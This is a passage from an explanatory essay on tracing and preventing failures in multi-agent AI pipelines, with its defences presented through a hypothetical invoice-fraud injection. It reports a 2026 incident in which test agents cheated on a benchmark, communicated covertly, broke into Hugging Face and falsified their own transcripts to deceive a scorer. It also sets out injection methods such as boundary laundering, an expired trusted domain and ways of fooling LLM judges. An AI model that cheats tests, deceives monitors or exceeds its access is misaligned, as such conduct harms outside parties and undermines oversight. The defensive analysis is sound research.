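The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The paper concludes that human approval is meaningful only if the person can see into the process independently. Here, the employee could call the supplier on a number from the company's own files, because a number in the summary might belong to the attacker.

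The approval also adds a named person to the log as the one who authorised the payment. This seems to settle the question of authority, but it could mislead investigators about the cause, because a click on "approve" looks the same whether the employee called the supplier or just read the summary. The employee may take the blame for a failure they had no realistic way to prevent. Solozobov uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position.

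### Do more layers make a decision harder to trace?

Each layer adds a record, so adding one does not necessarily make a decision harder to trace. Without the judge, for example, the log would contain no verdict. Agents can also document much more than human organisations do, because they communicate in text that software can store in full. When a clerk changes a supplier's account after a phone call, the reason may exist only in the clerk's memory.

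Human organisations are an imperfect standard. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law and economics of delegation to AI and notes that people who delegate work have always known less about it than those who carry it out. But Kolt doubts that monitoring, the usual remedy, will work well for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

Information theory helps to separate the two sides of this argument. Let X be the origin of the account number, Y the reader agent's summary and Z the payment agent's proposal. If the payment agent learns about X only through the summary, then

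I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one item reveals about another. The proposal can't reveal more about the account number's origin than the summary did, and each further hand-off of this kind can only preserve or reduce that information. Someone who has only the final message is therefore usually worse off after each added layer. But the inequality doesn't apply to someone who has all the messages and the original text. For that person, an extra layer removes nothing and only adds material to search.

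*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates the effect of adding agents from the effect of summarising. Either a single agent played eight rounds of a small game with hidden rules, keeping its full history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain had learned only about as much as the single agent had after four. This loss disappeared when each new agent received the complete record. When each new agent still received only a short note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest.

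Changing agents therefore caused no loss in this experiment, and most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Liu measured how well agents learned, not how well investigators could trace a decision, but repeated summaries are likely to make tracing harder too. A company can reduce this problem by having each agent write its summary from the original record. But keeping that record has drawbacks. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent whose audit trail may contain intimate patient information.

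How much of a decision can be traced also depends on the kind of layer. Solozobov compared four types of decision system by the evidence each produces about a decision's context, logic, thresholds, quality, overrides and timing.

| System | Share of the six kinds of evidence produced by design | Share with half credit for evidence that needs extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.83 | 0.92 |
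| Trained model with rules | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Trained model with human review | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Several AI agents | 0.00 | 0.17 |

In this comparison, decisions are easier to trace when a trained model is combined with rules than when it is combined with human review, even though the version with rules is more automated. Solozobov gives the example of a transaction with a fraud score of 0.72 that escapes review because the threshold is 0.75. An investigator can check both numbers and ask whether the threshold was sensible, whereas a human reviewer may record only the decision.

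The scores are one researcher's judgements, not measurements of working systems. The zero for agents means that none of the six kinds of evidence is fully available without extra tools, though agents can still leave some evidence. Solozobov also assumes that agents divide and delegate work freely. The invoice pipeline has four fixed steps, so it would probably be easier to trace than the zero suggests.

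An added layer is most useful for tracing when it records a fact that didn't come through the layers before it. A rule layer that compared the two account numbers would log both and the mismatch. A reviewer agent could also record such a fact if it opened the supplier file and saved what it found. Another judge that read the same summary would add only a second "approve" to the record, and investigators would have one more component to rule out.

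Even the format of a message can help. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight from the wrong airport because a free-text request omits the departure airport. When the request is a form, the empty field makes the booking agent stop and ask. The company could likewise require the reader agent to name the source of any change of account. An injected agent might enter a false source, but investigators would then have a specific claim to check.

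## How reliably a failure can be traced to an agent and a step

Even if the company keeps every message and the text extracted from the invoice, someone still has to find the step where the payment went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. A person can search a four-step pipeline by hand, but some systems take more than a hundred steps to finish a task, so researchers have tried using language models to do the search.

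### The decisive error

A run can contain several mistakes, and some of them make no difference to the result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore define the cause of a failure by a counterfactual test. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep everything before it and let the later steps change in response. If τ′ is the new run, the mistake is a decisive error when

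Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the actions after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would include repairing unrelated later mistakes, so even a harmless early mistake could count as decisive. It makes more sense to read the definition as letting the later agents respond to the corrected step as they normally would.

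Even on that reading, the test gives odd answers when two checkers could each have stopped the error. Suppose the attacker had changed the visible account number on the invoice. The reader agent copies it correctly. A judge and then a reviewer agent miss the mismatch and approve the payment, though both have access to the supplier file.

- If one refusal is enough to stop a payment, correcting either checker would have saved the money. Both errors are decisive, and the judge gets the blame only because it runs first.
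- If the payment goes ahead unless both refuse, correcting one checker changes nothing. Neither error is decisive, so the test finds no cause, although both checkers failed.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. Blocking the payment protects the money but leaves the supplier unpaid. If the run succeeds only when the supplier receives the €18,400, then a run that blocks the payment still fails, so neither checker's error is decisive under either rule.

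The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) suggests extending attribution to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes. That would fit the case of the two checkers better than attributing the failure to only one of them. But Zhang and colleagues' dataset and a newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), both score an answer against one responsible agent and one decisive step.

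### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, from agents running on GPT-4o. The other system, Magentic-One, is a general-purpose team of five agents designed by hand. The questions came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks for AI assistants.

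Three experts divided the logs and marked the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so they discussed those cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. The experts judged what a correction would have changed by reading the logs, without rerunning the tasks, so some of the model answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

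GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read the log in order and stopped at the first step it flagged as a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake, until one step remained. The table averages results from tests in which GPT-4o had the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it didn't.

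| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that "the best method" had 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step, but these figures come from two methods. All-at-once reading was best at naming the agent, and step-by-step reading was best at naming the step. Averaged the same way, random guessing names the correct step 11.6% of the time, less than three percentage points below the best method. On the generated systems, all three methods did worse than chance at naming the step when GPT-4o wasn't given the correct answer. An investigator of the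 invoice payment would be in a better position, because the company knows which account should have received the money.

Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, partly because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, if the same agent acted at both the chosen step and the correct one. Naming the right agent is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the cause.

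Longer logs made the task harder. The generated systems took at most ten steps, while the Magentic-One runs took between 5 and 130. In runs of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never named the right step. If an answer within five steps of the labelled one counts as correct, all-at-once reading was right in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs. An answer that close could save an investigator a lot of reading in a long run, but it rules out few steps in a run of ten.

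Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One runs, it named the right step 12.3% of the time, up from 7.9%, but used about 70% more tokens. Reasoning models helped less consistently. OpenAI's o1 named the right step in 13.8% of those runs when it read the log step by step, but DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

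The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. That result could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help a company explain one missing payment to its supplier.

### What improved the results in 2026

Those tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. The gains that researchers reported in 2026 came largely from methods designed for this task.

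*StepFinder* (2026) replaced prompting with a dedicated model that treats a run as a sequence and looks for abrupt changes. It beat step-by-step prompting by 9.5% on the generated systems and by more than 200% on the Magentic-One runs, where the baseline was low. If step-by-step prompting identified the right step about 8% of the time, as in the original experiment, tripling that gives roughly one run in four. StepFinder also gives extra weight to early steps, which suits a dataset that labels the earliest decisive error but might help less where people define the cause differently. The model ranks the suspicious steps, so an investigator can check a short list instead of relying on one answer.

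By October 2026, the EMFA method had the best reported accuracy at naming the step on both parts of Who&When. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it overtook the previous leader, CHIEF, by modelling how an error spreads from one step to later ones. This makes sense for pipelines, where a false account number may look equally suspicious in every message that repeats it. But both EMFA and CHIEF became worse at naming the agent on some longer runs, possibly because they miss failures that don't fit the structure their designers expected. Naming the step also remained markedly harder than naming the agent for every method in the comparison.

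*ASCon* (2026) reports much higher figures, 81.6% for the agent and 63.9% for the step. These are macro-averages, which give small categories the same weight as large ones. Its model combines the context around each step with information about how the agent behaves during the run. These results come from a different test, so comparing 63.9% with the original 14.2% would exaggerate the progress. Comparing ASCon with other methods on the same data is more informative. The gap between the agent and step figures was 17.7 percentage points for ASCon and between 21.9 and 40.6 for the others.

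A company could reasonably use such a tool to decide where to start reading, but disciplining an employee or billing a vendor based on its answer would be risky.

### Finding every error in a trace

*TRAIL* (2025) requires a model to find and classify all the errors in a trace, rather than one decisive error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes the full benchmark as 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, an average of nearly six per trace. The traces follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, and each label points to a span, a recorded unit of work such as a tool call. Bappy and colleagues used almost all of the benchmark to derive their attack classes.

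The more than 20 error classes include planning mistakes, tool misuse, faulty reasoning, exhausted resources and violated instructions. For each error, annotators recorded the location, evidence, a description and the level of impact (low, medium or high). The traces of the single-agent programming tasks are much longer than the rest.

The scoring measures separately whether a model finds the right location, whether it assigns the right class, and whether it does both for the same error. The third measure is closest to what an investigator needs, because knowing only that some tool call went wrong would still leave the trace to search, and the location alone wouldn't show what to fix.

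But even a model that found all six errors in a typical trace would not have shown which one caused the failure. The impact ratings help, but a high-impact error may not be decisive if a later agent corrected it. Who&When has the opposite limitation, because it records only one mistake even when a run contains several. For the invoice, a useful diagnosis would include the reader agent's obedience to the hidden passage, the judge's approval and the missing comparison with the supplier file.

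Who&When collects agents' own mistakes on ordinary questions, and nobody attacked the TRAIL runs, so neither benchmark tests whether a model can trace a failure to a cause that an attacker planted. Good results on them might not carry over to prompt injection, because an attacker can try to make the harmful step look routine, while an agent's own mistake may leave odd reasoning or a failed tool call in the trace. The model searching for the cause would also have to read the attacker's text, which could mislead it as it misled the reader agent.

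The definition also doesn't cover the attacker, because it attributes every failure to an agent and a step. In the invoice example, an investigation could at best trace the failure to the reader agent at the step where it obeyed the passage. The company would learn which agent to protect, but not who altered the file.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and many of them looked for ways to cheat. No outsider had planted instructions for them, so this was not a prompt-injection case. It is relevant to traceability because investigators had to work out afterwards what a large number of agents had done.

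OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate report the same day with the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact confidential information from the report, but the investigators stand by their conclusions.

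Hugging Face made its own reconstruction of the intrusion by running analysis agents based on language models over the full action log (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Its account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, recovered from logs on a sandbox that the attackers had used.

| Record | What investigators had | Main gap |
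|---|---|---|
| Message board | 1.2 million entries, which METR assembled into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | Some agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, with actions and written reasoning | No exact times for individual actions, and some missing or falsified parts |
| Hugging Face's action log | About 17,600 recovered actions | Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motives |

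The two companies' records became much more useful once shared identifiers connected them, because each company had detailed records of only part of the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI recounts that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

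#### How investigators read the records

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could identify the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

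OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts that it had found by searching for any use of the message board. Some were already in the first set. With this second set, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely agent. This is a much better result than any in the attribution benchmarks, but the task was easier. An investigator can find who wrote a message by searching for its text, while finding a decisive error requires judging what would have happened without it.

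The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them. Agents sometimes learned the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and METR used these moments as fixed points to estimate the times between them. When METR hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to occur close together, which makes the test easier than the real task. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, which could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

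Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description.

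Using GPT-5.6 Sol also created a conflict of interest of sorts, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. The investigators thought they couldn't have done the work in the available time without AI. Their report is probably the best public evidence of how a recent model performs as an investigator of other agents. The model was fast and often useful, but the investigators had to check its work by hand and couldn't check all of it.

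#### What they could not settle

Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, on the mistaken assumption that an automated scorer would check the transcripts for cheating. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command while another ran, or to replace a command's output. METR found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but subtler falsification would have been harder to detect, and the automated search missed some known cases.

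OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That seems to conflict with METR's finding of false output in the transcripts it received. Both could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report establishes whether they are. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

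Technical faults left other gaps. When the software running an agent reset, recent activity disappeared from the agent's transcript, but messages already on the board remained. One agent noticed messages it had written but couldn't remember sending. METR estimates that its data covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

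The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred from the recovered actions that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR read messages and written reasoning from many agents and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. This explanation fits the agents' belief that a correct answer alone wouldn't be enough to pass. But METR relied on written reasoning, which may not faithfully reflect the models' actual reasoning, and on summaries by analysis agents that made mistakes.

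The breach also has no obvious decisive error. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and another gained the ability to run commands on the company's servers the following afternoon. Correcting either error might only have delayed the breach, because hundreds of agents were soon working on the same problem and sharing their discoveries. Zhang and colleagues also assume in their definition that exactly one agent acts at each step, but here many acted at once. OpenAI instead attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible test tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work.

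## Tracking the origin of information and blocking actions by it

Investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to work out afterwards what information had reached which agent. Information-flow control keeps such a record while the agents run, and uses it to decide what they may do. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary software in the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by a team adapting it to agents, describes three steps:

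1. Software labels every item that enters the system. One part of the label records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may receive the item.
2. Any item derived from others inherits the most restrictive combination of their labels.
3. Before a tool runs, fixed code compares the labels with a policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

If item z comes from x and y, then

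label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔, called the join, gives the mildest label that is at least as strict as both. A single untrusted source therefore makes the result untrusted, and only people who may receive both x and y may receive z. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent is about to answer an email from Marco after reading sales figures from Priya. Only Alex and Priya may read the figures, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's email. The reply draws on both, so only Alex may read it, and the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

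The protection depends on correct labels and a suitable policy. No model has to judge whether the text looks hostile, so rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker.

### The invoice, label by label

Suppose the company labels its payment pipeline in this way.

| Item | Derived from | Trust | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance team's request to pay the bills due | Original item | Trusted | Finance, bank |
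| Text extracted from the invoice | Original item | Untrusted | Finance, bank, supplier |
| Reader agent's summary | Request and invoice text | Untrusted | Finance, bank |
| Proposed transfer | Summary | Untrusted | Finance, bank |
| Judge's approval | Summary and proposed transfer | Untrusted | Finance, bank |
| Account number in the supplier file | Original item | Trusted | Finance, bank |

The policy lets the transfer tool run only if the account number is trusted and the bank is allowed to receive the payment details. The bank is allowed to, but the account number is untrusted because it came from the invoice through the summary, so the software blocks the €18,400 payment. The judge's approval doesn't help the attacker, because the judge read the summary and its verdict is therefore also labeled untrusted. If the hidden passage had instead told an agent to email the payment details to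 an outsider, the software would have blocked the email because the outsider isn't on the list of allowed recipients.

The same policy would block a legitimate invoice if the pipeline copied the account number from it, so the company has to take the number from its own supplier file. But if the software searches that file for the supplier named on the invoice, the result still depends on untrusted text, and a strict system will label it untrusted too. The company could instead start from its own purchase order, which names the supplier and the agreed price, and use the invoice only to check whether the bill matches the order.

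### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is based on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern splits an agent into a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that can't. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL applies it:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a short Python program for the task.
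2. A special interpreter runs the program and stores what the tools return in variables. The privileged model never sees the contents.
3. Where the task requires understanding a text, the program sends it to the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against the security policies.

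A hostile document can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps to the program. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

Control-flow integrity alone would not protect the company's money. The program for paying an invoice already includes a transfer, so the attacker only needs to supply a false account number, which the quarantined model might extract. CaMeL would stop the transfer only if someone had also written a policy for the account number.

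Researchers commonly test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Testers plant injections in these environments. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure there than defences that mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request or filter the available tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Peters-Gill's co-author Ilia Shumailov also worked on CaMeL.

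### How FIDES tracks labels

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) adds labels to the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses a tool call, sees the result and chooses again. It doesn't require the whole plan in advance.

The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, has its own label. When a tool returns something with a stricter label, the software puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into a new variable and inherits the label. The model can also open a variable, but then the whole context takes on the stricter label, and the policy may block later tool calls.

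The software checks the call and each of its arguments separately, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for an email while accepting untrusted text in the body. FIDES can also account for how much information an answer carries. An untrusted yes or no leaves little room for an injection, so a policy may accept it but reject an untrusted sentence.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, both running on GPT-4o. The table shows successful injections, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

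| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy check accounts for the absence of successful attacks, since the ordinary agent also had none with it. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with its policy completed 50% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. A stronger model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES did 16 percentage points better than the ordinary agent under the policy. Without policy checks, it was only 6.3 points behind the unprotected agent.

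The zeros are also partly due to how Costa and colleagues assigned labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to guess where attacks will come from.

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed resemble the invoice case. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. Costa and colleagues count such failures as intended. FIDES also takes longer and uses more tokens, because each question to the quarantined model adds a turn and Costa and colleagues had not yet optimised the system for efficiency.

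### Pipelines and newer models

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting it in every agent doesn't protect a pipeline. In their demonstration, an orchestrator asked one agent to retrieve job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The orchestrator's planner never saw the instruction, but the planner's program inserted the summary containing it into the message for the sending agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner added an email to an outside address.

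Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to the next. They also prove more generally that if agents can pass on what they have read, then in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source, some user request lets untrusted text steer an agent.

Multi-CaMeL splits each hand-off into a message and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects a message that depends on any tool's output, so retrieved material must be passed as a value. The receiving planner can use the value but can't read it, and the value keeps its label. This enforces the content boundary between data and instructions that Bappy and colleagues found missing in current pipelines.

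To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL greatly benefits the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so this benchmark can't measure what CaMeL adds to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling GPT-5.5 immune, because stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed.

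On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance problems, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. Sometimes a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the parent's program continued without detecting the mismatch.

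All the agents in these tests ran without data policies. The results are therefore evidence that multi-CaMeL keeps attackers from adding steps to a plan, but they don't show whether it would stop a false account number in a planned payment.

Other 2026 tests had mixed results. *A2M* (2026), a paper mainly about attacks, tested a defence modelled on FIDES with the model GLM-4.6. Success rates for three kinds of attack fell to between 11.1% and 22.9%, so an imitation of FIDES may protect much less than the original did on AgentDojo. Prismata, a system from UC Berkeley, labels the parts of a web page and hides or locks those that strangers could have written. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era* (2026) reports that Prismata cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7% in a realistic test environment. Task success without attacks fell only slightly, from an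 already low 29.9% to 26.6%.

### Design patterns for pipelines

A company can apply the same principle without tracking labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) requires that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Four of the paper's six patterns suit pipelines.

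| Pattern | What it forbids once untrusted text arrives | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Any tool call outside a list fixed beforehand | The content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Any harmful action by the models that each read one document, and any output beyond a restricted form such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
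| Dual LLM | Tool use by the model that reads the text, and reading of its answer by the model with tools | The value that passes between them unread |
| Code-then-execute, as in CaMeL | Any change to a program written beforehand | The values the program processes |

The two remaining patterns suit chatbots better. An action-selector picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. Context minimisation deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so an injection in the prompt can't affect the answer.

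Map-reduce seems the best fit for invoices, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a similar example. A separate model would read each invoice and return only whether it matches the order. Ordinary code would then collect the answers and pay from the company's own records. At worst, a tampered invoice could get itself wrongly marked as a match, but it couldn't affect how the pipeline handles any other invoice.

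Every pattern rules out some useful tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

### Rules that look only at the action

A simpler measure is to check only whether the proposed action is allowed, regardless of where the request came from. An article published by O'Reilly recommends this, arguing that an attacker can disguise an instruction in endless ways, while whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. The action has to arrive as a structured tool call with separate fields. If it arrived as a sentence, another model would have to interpret it, and that model could also be vulnerable to injection.

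In the article's example, a purchasing agent's contract allows invoices of up to $50,000 from approved vendors and requires a person's approval above $10,000. The €18,400 invoice is under the limit and comes from an approved supplier. A person would have to approve it, but the contract has no field for the bank account, so the code wouldn't detect that the account had changed. The article also recommends checking proposed values against the company's own records, which here would have to include the account number.

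A fixed rule can also fail when circumstances change after it is written. The article describes a 2025 demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce in which researchers at the security firm Noma planted an injection in a web form and got the agent to send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

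NVIDIA's red team also puts fixed controls first in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026), which covers six months of tests on several agents. The agents that the team could exploit usually had the same faults: unauthorised people could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, their network connections were unrestricted, or they had access to plain-text passwords.

According to the post, three techniques reliably defeated system prompts and LLM judges. One was to invent a context that made a harmful request look legitimate. Judges that reviewed commands also tended to approve routine ones, such as installing a package, which an attacker could use to run harmful code. Strict limits on network connections slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable, but some agents still revealed passwords through the chat window. The post gives no success rates, and one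 of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own.

Rules on actions are easier to add to existing software than labels, and in Yang's tests the cases they missed were mostly different from those LLM judges missed. But rules can't distinguish between identical actions with different origins. They treat a €9,000 payment to a new account the same way whether the request came from the purchasing manager or from a stranger's document.

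### The label as evidence

A label used to block an action also helps to explain it afterwards. In the company's earlier log, the reader agent's note about a confirmed change of account no longer identified its source. Under information-flow control, software outside the model attaches the label, so an injected agent can't remove it. If the label identifies the file as well as marking it as untrusted, the log will show that the new account number and the supposed confirmation both depended on the invoice.

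*AOHP* (2026) describes an Android-based operating system for agents. It uses labels to track private data as the agent copies and combines it, and the resulting path also serves as an audit trail from the source to the final action. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) recommends FIDES to companies that need an audit trail, because FIDES records the labels and the policy decision for every call.

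Such a trail usually shows too many sources, because a label records everything that could have influenced an item. The label on a summary of twelve documents lists all twelve as possible causes, which narrows the search but doesn't identify the document that made the difference. Labeling each field separately helps. Costa and colleagues also point to research by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), who look for a smaller set of messages that yields a similar answer and then regenerate the answer from those messages alone.

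The trail can also miss a source. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers information that passes directly from one item to another, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Similarly, CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, a flaw that Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge in their own system. A trusted label therefore doesn't prove that hostile text had no influence.

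### Limits and replies

Labels tend to spread until the agent can do very little. In Costa and colleagues' test, the policy cut the ordinary agent's success in Slack from 93.3% to 20.0%, because one untrusted message restricted everything that followed. The usual remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the planner's context. In FIDES, this raised the Slack figure to 47.6%, still about half of what the unprotected agent achieved. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this separation as the reason Dual LLM designs allow more flexible control. Microsoft also suggests telling the planner about labels and policies so it can avoid plans the software would block.

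Another option is to ask a person to approve any call the policy would block. This allows some of the blocked tasks to go ahead, but it again relies on approvers who get tired and click through without checking. Microsoft proposes showing approvers where the untrusted data came from. In the invoice example, a warning that the new account number appears only in the invoice would be far more useful than the reader agent's summary.

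Someone also has to write the policies. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's labelling software, a developer specifies for each tool a policy, the format of its results and a function that passes on labels. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies didn't fit the common test set-up. Another defence would have needed newly audited safeguards for all 349 test environments.

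Default labels can reduce the work of labelling. Microsoft suggests treating results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted, and results from tools that require a login as private. But defaults can be wrong. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, treats unlabelled tools as trusted, and Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse this. The software that connects agents to GitHub labels files from private repositories as trusted, although an employee could paste a hostile document into one. Prismata uses language models to assign the labels, which saves labour but makes the protection depend on a model's judgement again.

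FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so an injection in one would reach the planner with a trusted label. *PACE* (2026) covers deployments where an attacker may have written some of those descriptions, for example through a malicious connector.

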